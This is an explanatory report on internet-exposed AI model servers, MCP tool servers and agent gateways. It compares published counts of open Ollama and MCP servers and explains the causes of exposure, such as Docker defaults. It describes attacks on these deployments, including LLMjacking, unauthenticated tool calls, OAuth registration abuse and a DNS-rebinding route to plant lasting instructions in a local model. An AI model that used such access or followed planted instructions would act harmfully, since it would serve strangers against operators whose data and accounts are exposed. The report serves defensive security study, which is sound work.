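# Attacks on weakly protected AI agents and model servers

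## What is an AI deployment, and how can a stranger reach it?

An AI deployment is the programs, machines and accounts through which a person or organisation uses an AI model. Whoever runs the deployment is its operator, as distinct from the people who wrote the software or trained the model. Some operators only send requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for the answers. Others download a publicly released model and run it on their own hardware, and many do both. Operators also connect models to tools such as email, files and databases. A model that uses such tools to work through a task step by step is called an agent.

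Every part of a deployment receives requests, and a stranger's request looks much like the owner's. People often claim that attacks concentrate on the operators with the weakest protection. Testing that claim requires some terms, most of which are older than AI.

### One small firm

A hypothetical firm of fifteen people sells boat parts. On an office computer with a good graphics card, it runs a model server, a program that loads a model and answers requests over a network. The firm uses Ollama, which is easy to install on a single machine; a firm with heavier traffic might choose vLLM. Staff use the model to summarise suppliers' documents that they would rather not send elsewhere.

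The firm also wants the model to look things up in its order database, so it adds a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a firm offers its data through an MCP server and an AI application connects to that server as a client. The protocol's documentation gives the example of a database server that offers a tool for running queries, a description of the database's layout, and a prompt with a few worked examples. The client first requests a list of the tools. The model then picks one, and the client calls it with the details filled in. A salesperson can ask who bought a certain propeller last year and get an answer from the order records.

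The firm uses an account with a commercial AI provider for harder work. Programs access the account with an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it use the service at the account owner's expense. The firm's key is stored in a script that drafts replies to customers.

If the firm later lets staff send instructions to an agent from their phones, it will also need an agent gateway, the network-facing part of an agent system through which users or programs tell the agent what to do. A stranger who reaches an unguarded gateway can direct the agent and, through it, every tool the agent can use.

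### The open port

Data travels across the internet between IP addresses, which are numbers that identify machines on a network. One machine may run many programs that accept connections, so each program also uses a port, a number between 0 and 65,535. Ollama's default port is 11434.

A program also has a listening address, which determines where connections may come from. The address 127.0.0.1 means "this machine", so a program that listens there accepts connections only from other programs on the same computer. The address 0.0.0.0 means every network connection the machine has. Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, and one setting changes that to 0.0.0.0. Ollama's local service requires no login, which is reasonable while only the person at the keyboard can reach it, but changing the address does not add a login.

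People have ordinary reasons to change this default. In the boat-parts firm, a colleague at the next desk wants to use the model. The default can even block software on the same computer. Kube Agentic Networking, from the community around the container software Kubernetes, covers such a case in its guide *Connecting the adk-agent to Ollama on Linux*. An agent cannot reach Ollama because the agent's container counts as a separate machine, and the guide's remedy is to have Ollama listen on all interfaces. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a pattern in which developers of AI serving software assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one.

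The effect of the change depends on where the machine is. In the office, the firm's router gives each computer a private address that doesn't work outside the office network, so outsiders see only the router. This is called network address translation, or NAT, and *Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) notes that port scanning is useless against most devices behind it. So with 0.0.0.0 in the office, the colleague can connect but the rest of the world usually can't. Suppose the office computer gets too slow, and the firm rents a machine in a data centre and copies the settings across. The rented machine has a public address. Unless a firewall (a filter that blocks connections by port or origin) keeps outsiders out, the same setting makes the machine an open server, which anyone on the internet can reach and use without logging in.

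Listening only on 127.0.0.1 does not always keep strangers out. An operator can leave Ollama on that address and still publish it through a second program on the same machine that relays outside traffic. A web browser is also a local program, so a malicious web page can sometimes use DNS rebinding, a trick with internet names, to send requests through it to services on the visitor's own computer. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification that covers network connections, sets only one absolute security requirement for this transport, a check against DNS rebinding. It says that servers "SHOULD" listen only on 127.0.0.1 when running locally and "SHOULD" authenticate all connections, which in a technical standard is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions.

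### The unprotected tool server

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person may do. The boat-parts firm needs both if it wants every salesperson to read orders but only the bookkeeper to delete them. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server with access control must return error code 401 when a token (a temporary pass that a client presents) is invalid or expired, which is an authentication failure. The draft recommends 403 when a valid token has too few permissions, which is an authorisation failure. Some software uses the codes differently. On the model server in Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a missing key produces 401 and a wrong key produces 403, though both are authentication failures. The draft makes access control optional for MCP servers.

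An MCP server without a login, unlike an open model server, can give strangers access to other systems, such as the firm's database. The database has a password, but the MCP server holds that password so that it can run queries. Wiz, a cloud security company that sells protection against such problems, calls this kind of server a privileged proxy in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, because it uses its stored credentials on behalf of any caller. The database receives a valid password and returns the data. Strangers need no special knowledge of the firm, because a generic client can connect to any MCP server and get a list of its tools.

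Wiz notes that many servers accept anonymous callers by design, which matters when counting exposed servers. A well-built server can show anyone its list of tools but refuse to run them. A public weather service with no login, for example, harms nobody. The danger depends on what the tools can do and which credentials the server holds. A local MCP server can also avoid the network entirely by exchanging data directly with a program on the same machine, without opening a port.

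Operators usually add a missing login with a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes on to the server only those that meet its rules. An operator might want one even when the server checks keys itself. vLLM's *Security* warns that the built-in API key covers only some of the addresses at which the server takes requests, and that a caller without a key can still use others, some of which run the model or control the server. It recommends a proxy that allows a short list of functions, blocks the rest, and handles logins, rate limits and logging. The protection depends on how the proxy is configured. Ollama's documentation gives a sample configuration for the popular proxy Nginx that forwards every request and checks no login. An operator who copies it unchanged onto a public machine lets outsiders use Ollama without a login, even though Ollama itself still listens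 only on 127.0.0.1.

### The leaked key

The firm cannot block strangers from reaching the commercial provider's service, which is public by design and uses keys to distinguish customers from everyone else. If the employee who wrote the customer-reply script posts it online with the key inside, anyone who finds the key can use the firm's account from anywhere, without going through the firm's router or firewall. Ollama also sells access to hosted models, and its keys for that service work until the owner revokes them. Both Ollama and Red Hat tell users to keep keys out of source code.

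LLMjacking means using someone else's model server or AI account without permission (LLM stands for large language model). It covers both a stranger who sends questions to the firm's open Ollama server and one who spends the firm's money with a stolen key. Defenders have to watch for the two in different places. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe this as a shift from asking who connects to asking who has a key and what they do with it.

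### How strangers find a server, and how researchers watch them

A stranger can find the boat-parts firm's server without having heard of the firm. IPv4, the older and still dominant form of IP address, allows only about 3.7 billion usable public addresses, and a computer can try them all. ZMap, a free scanning tool from 2013, can send 1.488 million probes a second over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. At that speed, checking one port on every address takes about forty minutes. *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* (2023) estimates that checking all 65,000 or so ports on every address would take 5.6 years with the same tool and connection.

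Companies run such scans continuously and sell the results. Shodan, which opened in 2009, describes itself as a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys began in 2015 as an academic project and is now a company. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a paper by its staff, explains their method. The scanner first sends a minimal probe to see whether anything responds at an address and port. If something does, it tries the opening exchange of one protocol after another until it can identify the program. Censys scans about two hundred common or important ports daily and all ports roughly every nine months. It also uses statistical models to guess where else to look.

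These indexes are incomplete, which affects any count of AI servers. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys holds 98% of the services on the ten busiest ports at any moment, and 62% across all ports. Shodan's *Explore the Platform* says that Shodan crawls the entire internet every week. That can hardly include every port, because in a comparison by Censys, a competitor, Shodan had only 10% of the services that five search engines together found on the less common ports. Servers also go online and offline, and many change address. A snapshot count gives the servers that one scan found, while a cumulative count gives all the distinct addresses that scans found over months, so the cumulative count can grow while the number of machines stays the same.

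Censys' scan for *MCP Servers on the Internet* listed the tools that servers advertised but never ran them, so its data cannot show which tools would have worked. Censys judged that one server was most likely a decoy, though its name suggested a large company's production system and it had what looked like a store of API keys.

A honeypot is a decoy server set up only to record whoever contacts it. Legitimate users have no reason to connect, so every visit is worth examining. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a honeypot for AI services that imitates model servers, agent gateways and commercial providers. It returns prepared answers, runs no model and executes nothing that a visitor submits. A visitor who asks a question that requires reasoning may therefore notice that it is a decoy.

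Attackers scan too, some of them from a botnet, which is many hijacked machines under one party's control. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that variants of Mirai, a botnet of household devices, had ZMap built in between 2021 and 2023. Other attackers may not run their own scans, since there is evidence that attackers look up vulnerable systems in Shodan and Censys.

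### Three claims inside one

The claim that attacks concentrate on the weakest operators can mean that exposure, attack attempts, or harm is concentrated among them. Each version needs different data, so the evidence supports them to different degrees.

Exposure is the easiest to measure, since scans record it directly. But scans find addresses, and an address in a large cloud provider's network may belong to a student or a bank. To show that exposure is concentrated among weak operators, researchers would need to identify the operators and count protected servers as well as open ones. If small firms ran nine in ten open servers but also nine in ten of all servers, their servers would be no more likely than others to be open. "Weak" also needs a definition separate from exposure, such as having few staff or no security team. If it just means "has no login", the claim is true by definition.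 Port scans don't find leaked keys, so measuring those requires searching the places where keys turn up.

Honeypots, which are decoy systems, are the natural way to measure attack attempts, but researchers must first decide which visits to count. Hammouchi and Lenzini sort visitors into five classes, from scanners that send the same few probes to every reachable machine to actors who carry on long sessions with an agent's tools. The scanners don't choose their targets, so their visits can't reveal a preference for weak operators. Not every scanner is hostile, either. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues attribute 35% of internet-wide TCP scan packets (TCP carries most web traffic) in early 2024 to ZMap, mostly from security companies and cloud providers, and they note that intent is hard to infer from traffic that comes from shared networks. A preference for weak operators would show up in a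 comparison of otherwise identical decoys, rather than in the number of visits to a single unprotected one. The decoys could differ in whether they require a login, or in whether they carry a small firm's name or a hospital's.

Harm is the hardest to measure. Wiz notes that a malicious call to an unprotected MCP server looks almost the same as a legitimate one, with no failed login to set off an alarm, so the boat-parts firm could lose its customer list and never know. Misuse of its open model server might show up only as a slow machine, while misuse of its key produces a bill. Records that depend on victims noticing will therefore contain more stolen keys than stolen data, and probably more large companies than small ones, since large companies are more likely to have someone reading the logs. Good evidence would need losses from operators of every size, collected the same way, and the number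 of operators of each size. It would also have to count victims separately from losses, because one careless team in a large company can lose more than a thousand hobbyists do together when strangers use their graphics cards.

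## How many model servers stand open on the internet, and who runs them?

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from 1,139 to 175,108, and the security company Cyera has estimated 300,000. Some teams counted every address they found over most of a year, while others counted machines on a single day. Most of the counts agree better than they seem to once you allow for that difference.

### The main counts

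The widest academic survey, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 popular programs for running or using AI models. The data come from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines much like Shodan. On 20 April 2025 FOFA listed 320,102 services running these programs, and 155,423 of them were Ollama. The rest included 6,077 vLLM servers, chat pages, image generators and 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general tool for writing code. More than 40% of the services used unencrypted HTTP, so anyone positioned between a user and the server can read the questions and answers.

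Hou and colleagues then sent requests without logging in. Of the Ollama listings, 14.69% answered, compared with 0.32% for vLLM and 0.02% for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. The paper's counts for the 13 programs that the team could compare add up to about 26,000 answering services out of 312,000, or roughly 8%. The rate of over 35% for Ollama in the paper's abstract comes from a trial on 877 listings and includes stock replies with no real content. Without those replies, the trial's rate was 15.28%, close to the 14.69% for the full set.

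SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* covers only Ollama, over a longer period. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys on scans from March to December 2025. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct hosts (machines distinguished by address) in 130 countries. *Ollama in the Wild*, by Xu, Li, Qiu and Sun for the 2026 Internet Measurement Conference, is a similar long-term count. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites its total of 152,137 Ollama endpoints over 362 days and compares it with the nearly 20,000 that Shodan listed.

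Snapshot counts are much smaller. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed services and offers alerts to their owners, found 12,269 servers without a login in February 2026 (*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, 2026). *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), from the security newsletter insecurestack, reports more than 25,000 from a Shodan query in April 2026.

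Rapid7, which sells security software, found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026, the newest count and one of the lowest. The scan read each server's list of models but sent nothing to the models. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the scan, including Rapid7's finding that more than half of the servers carried traces left by strangers.

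### From 175,108 addresses to 1,500 answers

The SentinelLABS count and *Ollama Drama* both use Censys scans from 2025, so comparing them shows how much the total depends on the counting method.

SentinelLABS had 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanner saw each running server about once a day, then about 24,700 servers were up at any one time, close to the 21,100 that Censys found on one day in September. The once-a-day rate is an assumption, but it fits the hosts seen most often. About 23,000 machines, or 13% of the hosts, appeared in more than 100 observations and account for nearly 76% of the total, an average of about 240 each.

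At the other extreme, 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once. Some were probably machines rented for an afternoon. Others may be the same home computer at different addresses, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. A home server whose address changed every week would add about 42 addresses to the cumulative count over 293 days. The scans can't distinguish these cases, so the number of machines behind the 175,108 addresses is unknown. The total also depends on how often the researchers scan and how strictly they discard doubtful cases, which may be why Xu and colleagues counted fewer endpoints over a longer period.

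Decoy servers, known as honeypots, also inflate the snapshots. More than half of Censys' 21,100 hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. An ordinary machine has little reason to run 49 services, and Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots. It dropped every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. SentinelLABS describes no such filter. Honeypots run day and night, so they are likely to be most common among the always-on hosts, and the steady core of 23,000 may contain many of them.

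Even the 10,600 may include some decoys, since the filter catches only those that imitate many services at once. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys from June to September 2026 that imitated only Ollama. Each returned a believable list of models, and the simpler version gave a fixed reply to any question. A scanner would have counted all four as open servers, and sending them a question would not have reliably exposed them as decoys.

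An open server is useful to a stranger seeking free computing only if one of its models answers. Censys sent two harmless questions, including "What is your purpose?", to every model listed by the 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 servers answered at least one. Hou and colleagues sent chat requests to 155,423 listings and got answers from 300. Part of the gap probably comes from how the teams asked, since a request to Ollama has to name a model that the server holds, and Censys took the names from each server's own list.

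The 1,500 is best treated as a minimum, because Censys could not always tell a refusal from a timeout. A model that isn't already in memory takes time to load, more than 50 seconds in the tests that Elzer and colleagues used to make their decoys realistic. When insecurestack sampled 254 servers in the European Union, 8–12% had a model in memory at any given time, and the rest were idle but reachable. A server that doesn't respond to prompts may still let a stranger add or delete models.

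### Growth that may not have happened

The number of reachable Ollama servers, decoys included, appears to have changed little between April 2025 and April 2026. Hou and colleagues got responses from 22,831 Ollama listings in April 2025, Censys found 21,100 hosts that September, and insecurestack found more than 25,000 through Shodan the following April. Cisco Talos, the security research team of the networking company Cisco, had found only 1,139 with the same Shodan query in September 2025. insecurestack attributes some of this 22-fold rise to better indexing by Shodan but argues that indexing alone can't explain it. However, the Censys count from the same month as the Talos scan suggests that most of the servers were already there and Shodan was missing them.

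The trend after that is less clear. Rapid7 counted 7,675 servers, well below LeakIX's 12,269 from nine months earlier and Censys' filtered 10,600 from the year before. Operators may have closed some servers, or Rapid7 may have filtered more strictly or tried fewer ports. More than a quarter of the servers that Censys kept were on ports other than 11434, so a scan of that standard port alone would miss them.

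Reports of rapid growth usually cover a broader category of software than model servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that Censys found 44 AI-related products at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, a 63% increase. The most common, on 113,926 hosts, is n8n, which automates workflows and can connect AI agents to other services. The count also includes the AI agent OpenClaw, which had no control panel until January 2026. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, which would be about half of the increase. Neither n8n nor OpenClaw is a model server. Sabin adds that the findings don't establish whether the systems can be exploited.

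Totals like these also depend on which products are counted. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), citing a preview of the same Censys study, reported 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026. The final report's figure for October 2025 is about 10% lower, so Censys evidently changed what it counted.

### Which count to use

| Question | Figure | Who measured it, and when | Main weakness |
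|---|---|---|---|
| How many Ollama servers can a stranger reach on a given day? | About 7,700 to 12,300 | Censys with likely decoys removed, September 2025; LeakIX, February 2026; Rapid7, in Cornelißen, November 2026 | Some decoys remain, and scans miss some servers |
| How many have a model that answers? | At least 1,500 | Censys, September 2025 | Slow servers may count as silent |
| How many stay up for months? | Up to 23,000 | SentinelLABS, 2025 | Probably includes many decoys |
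| How many addresses had an Ollama server at some point in a year? | 152,137 to 175,108 | Xu and colleagues, in Elzer and colleagues, 362 days; SentinelLABS, 293 days | One machine can have many addresses |
| How much AI software of all kinds is visible online? | 267,915 to 320,102 | Censys, in Pogorelec, July 2026; Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | Much of it is not a model server |

Cyera's estimate of 300,000 is almost certainly far too high as a count of Ollama servers open at one time. It is about twelve times the largest Ollama snapshot in the table and well above both cumulative Ollama counts. The figures nearest to it, from Hou and colleagues and from Censys, cover many programs besides Ollama.

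Only 32,355 of FOFA's 155,423 Ollama listings, about a fifth, were on the standard port, whereas most of those in Censys' filtered data were. That difference and the 85% that never answered give reason to doubt that most of FOFA's listings were working Ollama servers. Listings can also repeat. One domain name accounted for 6,206 of the 320,102 services, all served from two addresses.

Scans also miss servers. Censys left out those it could identify only by domain name. IPv6, the newer form of internet address, has too many addresses for scanners to try them all, so they may never find a server reachable only over IPv6. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) looked for model servers on IPv6 routers and gateways and confirmed only a small number. But routers seldom run AI models, so this result is weak evidence of how many open servers there are elsewhere on IPv6.

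### Who runs the servers

A server's address identifies the company whose network it is on. When SentinelLABS sorted its 175,108 hosts by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. With broader groups, telecom and home networks had 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both results accurate and attributes the difference to how the networks were classified. Between 16% and 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, had no label. Even a correct "telecom" label would not prove that a server is in a home, since telecom companies also sell lines to businesses.

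Hosts on home and telecom networks tended to hold more models but were less often running one when scanned. Hosts at small cloud companies were among the steadiest. A count of addresses therefore makes the operators look like mostly people at home, and changing home addresses inflate that count further, but someone looking for a server that will still be online the next day will more often find a rented machine. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 especially capable hosts that were up 87% of the time on average.

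LeakIX concludes that the open servers "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks," but its data don't settle that. The four networks at the top of its list are Amazon (1,686 servers), Hetzner (1,004), OVH (773) and Contabo (634), which together host a third of the 12,269 servers it counted. Hobbyists rent machines too, and the cheapest ones cost a few euros a month. insecurestack points out that European security and privacy rules assume somebody can identify the operator, which nobody can do from outside.

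Most of these projects seem modest, judging by the size of their models. In Censys' data, about 87% of the running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, which a good gaming graphics card can hold, and about 1% took up more than 50. Some could still belong to businesses, since a company like the boat-parts firm would also run a small model.

The leading countries vary with the counting method. Rapid7 found the most servers in Germany (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097). LeakIX ranked the United States first, followed by China, France and Germany. Hou and colleagues, counting all 15 programs, found the most services in the United States, where the total of 111,728 was nearly twice China's 56,593. Amazon's networks held 88,257 of the worldwide total. If many Amazon hosts are decoys, as Censys found for Ollama, part of the American lead is probably an artefact. Germany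 ranks high partly because the hosting companies Hetzner and Contabo are based there. insecurestack counted about 7,600 servers in the European Union, 3,550 of them in Germany. Because people rent machines across borders, these figures are a better guide to where the machines are than to where their operators live.

SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of the hosts advertise "tool-calling". In Ollama, this label means that the model can write a request to use a tool, but a separate program has to carry out the request. SentinelLABS takes the label as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach other systems, though the scans don't show how many have any tools attached.

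None of this establishes whether weak operators are overrepresented among the open servers, because no team identified operators by size or skill, and none has a good count of protected servers for comparison. The closest figure to such a count comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections. It found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login in front (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). That figure probably understates how common protection is, because a login can hide the software behind it, so a scanner may not recognise the server as AI. Some programs, such as Open WebUI, also have their own login and would count as unprotected on a test for an HTTP login.

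### Why the servers are open

An ordinary Ollama installation listens only on 127.0.0.1, as both SentinelLABS and Cornelißen explain, so Hou and colleagues are wrong to describe it as public by default. But if the server is opened to the internet, Ollama has no login to protect it and, according to LeakIX, doesn't warn the operator. Anyone who can reach the port can list, query, add and delete models, so an operator who meant to share only the models' answers has also shared control of the server.

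Often someone other than the user chose how the server is set up. Hosting companies publish tutorials for running Ollama on their machines, and insecurestack found one-click templates that install it with little or no advice on security. Censys also noticed servers at companies that appear to install Ollama for their customers, but could not tell how much control the customers have. Customers who buy these packages may never have seen the setting that exposes their server.

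Docker, a widely used program for running containers, can bypass Ollama's local-only default without the user changing any Ollama settings. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so Ollama must listen on the container's other addresses to be reachable from outside, and it relies on the container's network isolation to keep strangers out. The example command in Ollama's documentation publishes port 11434, and by default Docker makes published ports reachable from outside the machine. On a rented machine with a public address, running that command can be enough to create an open server.

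A firewall on the same machine may not help. Cornelißen notes that Docker routes its containers' traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so an operator can block the port in ufw and still have an open server. A firewall that the hosting company runs outside the machine would still block the port. LeakIX believes that most people install Ollama through Docker, though it gives no count. If so, many of the operators in these scans never changed the listening address and may well think they took precautions.

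Other software can also undo the default. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a case in NVIDIA's NemoClaw. When NemoClaw used Ollama on a Windows computer, it exposed Ollama's login-free interface, and a malicious web page could reach it by DNS rebinding and plant lasting instructions in a model. Such a machine can be behind a home router and missing from all of the counts.

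Ray, a framework for spreading computing jobs over many machines, is designed to run whatever code its users submit. Its developers deliberately leave isolation to the operator and expect Ray to sit inside a network that is already safe. Ollama's maintainers take a similar position on logins. Users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023, and a contributor submitted working code for one in September 2024. The maintainers rejected it, saying that operators need many different kinds of login and that a proxy in front of Ollama can provide them.

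LeakIX calls this negligence. It argues that most people who install Ollama are developers, researchers or hobbyists who won't set up a proxy just to use a model from another computer. It adds that without a login, anyone on the internet can try to exploit any flaw discovered in Ollama. About 1,000 of the 12,269 servers LeakIX counted were still running versions with a flaw, known since 2024, that lets an attacker take over the server.

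The maintainers are right that a proxy works when an operator sets it up properly. LeakIX's claim that "nobody does it" goes too far, because its count would not include an Ollama server behind a proper login. But 12,269 addresses still had open servers, and their operators, however many there are, had the same advice available.

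## How many agent tool servers and agent gateways let anyone in?

One large scan in 2026 found 3,233 MCP servers that list their tools without requiring a login, and another found 11,379. Fewer would let a stranger run those tools, and many of those are open on purpose. Counts of exposed agent gateways are higher, from about 21,000 to more than 135,000, but Censys found that most of the gateways it saw required a secret token.

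### What an open tool server gives away

An open model server mainly lets strangers use its computing power. If the boat-parts firm leaves its Ollama server open, a stranger can run prompts on the firm's graphics card or tamper with its models, but the server holds no customer records.

Anyone who can reach an open MCP server can use whatever the operator connected to it, because the server runs its tools with the operator's stored passwords. The server also lists its tools with plain-language descriptions, which developers write to tell models how to use them, and a person can follow them too. If one of the tools accepts any database query, a stranger can read the operator's whole order history and perhaps delete it.

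In April 2026 Censys collected the tool lists of 11,379 MCP services and sorted the services by tool name. It found 1,056 that offered access to databases, many through tools that accept any query. Another 687 offered some control over the machine itself, such as running commands or managing processes, and 145 handled email or other messages. About 90 servers had tools whose names amount to "run command". A stranger who can call such a tool can get into the machine without exploiting a software flaw. One server, apparently on a personal laptop, gave access to a full command line and the contents of the clipboard.

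Censys never ran the tools, and it hopes that many of the database servers are templates with no real data behind them. Many of the others were harmless. For example, 388 services gathered news and 411 dealt with financial markets, mostly by looking up prices. Operators of such services have little reason to require authentication.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined a random selection of open servers more closely. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of the selection, so their finding can't be used to estimate how common such exposures are.

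### Why one study found 40.55% and another 91.8%

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening handshake and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server should. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and 99 were genuine.

They then sorted the servers by login method. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no login to use their tools. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, a fixed secret that the client sends with each request. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. With OAuth, the user logs in through a service that the server trusts, and the client receives a temporary token with limited rights.

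For *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including MCP directories, software registries and scanning companies. Over four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 working servers and ran automated security tests on 414 of them. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

The two percentages differ partly because servers with a static key count as protected in the 40.55% figure and as unprotected in the 91.8% figure. If Zhou and colleagues had counted every server without OAuth, their figure would have been 69.55%. But a static key can still keep strangers out, and a long random one may be adequate for the boat-parts firm, which has fifteen staff and one database. Padilla did find servers whose keys were empty or easy to guess, but didn't say how many.

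Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose the 414 servers. The scanner confirmed a server only if it answered the opening request normally, and set aside any that returned a login error. A server that follows MCP's login rules rejects requests without a token, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to enter the sample.

In a separate count from the run of 21 July, Padilla found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let a caller use their tools without any credential. This is the better figure to compare with the 40.55%. Padilla's discussion treats the 91.8% as a rate of "unauthenticated servers", but the separate count doesn't support that.

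| Share | Of which servers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 40.55% | 7,973, Zhou and colleagues | No login of any kind in front of the tools |
| 69.55% | The same 7,973 | No OAuth, though some have a static key |
| 23% | 464 in one run, Padilla | Tools that run without any credential |
| 91.8% | 414 tested, Padilla | No OAuth, after most servers that refuse strangers had dropped out |

The 23% is lower than the 40.55% even though Padilla's method favoured open servers. One likely reason is that some servers show their tools to everyone and ask for a key only when somebody calls a tool. Zhou and colleagues assume that a client who can see the tools can also use them, but they leave checking most of the 3,233 to future work. They also note that FOFA and Shodan may miss servers behind a content delivery network, a service that stands between a website and its visitors. Large companies often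 use these networks, so the 40.55% may overstate the share of all MCP servers that are open.

Censys has the largest count, with 12,520 services on 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The count rose mostly because the new scanner was still finding services that already existed. The 12,520 completed a handshake with an unknown client, much like Padilla's 464. If 23% of them would also run tools for anyone, the total would be a little under 3,000. This is a rough guess, because the two searches found servers in different ways.

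There must be even fewer operators, because one address hosted 177 services and 319 services belonged to a single family of near-identical local-government assistants. Amazon's networks held 22.4% of the total, and Hetzner, which individuals and small teams often use, held 4.5%. As with model servers, these shares show where the machines are hosted but don't identify who runs them.

### Servers that vanish within days

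Of the 464 servers that Padilla reached on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) didn't answer on 24 July. Padilla takes this as a sign that people launch MCP servers as experiments or temporary test copies and then discard them. Some may only have been offline temporarily, for example if they ran on a laptop that was closed or a free hosting space that shuts down when idle. A single repeat scan can't distinguish these from servers that are gone for good.

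The servers that Padilla rated most dangerous were less likely to disappear, with only 9 of those 41 (22%) doing so. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, the short life of the average server is less reassuring than it seems, because the servers with real powers stay online after the throwaway demonstrations are gone. The turnover also makes it hard to warn operators. By the time a researcher finds contact details, the server may be gone and the same faulty code may be running at another address.

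Padilla went further than Zhou and colleagues by calling tools with test inputs, and filed 68 security advisories as a result. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared. One document-search tool passed whatever a visitor typed straight to its database, so a crafted search could return far more than it should. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

Some of the evidence is weaker. In another case, Padilla told a server's page-fetching tool to contact the internal address that provides temporary credentials in Amazon's cloud. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the credentials. But that address normally answers almost at once, so the delay could equally mean that the request never reached it and timed out.

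Padilla also reports 687 tools that run system commands without a login, across 640 servers. Censys had already published the same number as its count of services with any kind of system control, out of 12,520. The match may be a coincidence, but Padilla's count is hard to reconcile with the Censys finding of plainly named command tools on about 90 servers in a much larger set. Until somebody repeats Padilla's count, the Censys figures are safer to use.

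### When the login itself is faulty

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaw involves a step that most users never see.

When a user connects an AI application to a server with OAuth, the login service shows a page where the user approves the connection. It then sends the user's browser to the application's return address with a one-time code, which the application exchanges for a token. The login service must already know the application and its return address. There are too many AI applications to enter by hand, so many servers let an application register itself, a feature called dynamic client registration.

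On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register an application with any return address. An attacker can register one that returns to the attacker's own machine and send a victim the login link. If the victim approves on the genuine login page, a one-time code goes to the attacker, who can use it to get into the victim's account on that server. Seeing the return address might have alerted the victim, but 72 servers didn't show it on the approval page. On 81 servers, an application could skip or weaken PKCE, a check that ties the code to the application that asked for it.

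The team found a flaw in all 119 servers it tested, but the way it chose them limits what this shows. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised self-registration, which lets outsiders register an application. The team then removed 387 duplicates, 207 servers that failed to connect, 316 behind strict company access controls, and some smaller groups. The sample therefore left out many of the most carefully run servers, and every server in it had self-registration, the feature in which the most common flaw occurs. The result supports a narrower claim, that MCP servers with self-registration almost never check what outsiders register. The team also found 32 supposed OAuth servers that required no login, so the 40.55% figure is slightly too low for that reason.

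A login is still useful despite these flaws, because to exploit them an attacker has to persuade a particular user to follow a link and approve a request. A stranger can use a server with no login without anyone making a mistake at the time.

### How MCP's rules on logins changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no login system. Model Context Protocol (2024) let clients and servers agree on their own methods and invited suggestions for a later version. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system already controls who can run what.

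In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol added a full set of login rules based on OAuth 2.1. It made access control "OPTIONAL", and networked servers that had it "SHOULD" follow the rules but did not have to. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from then on, but that is true only for those who choose to use the rules.

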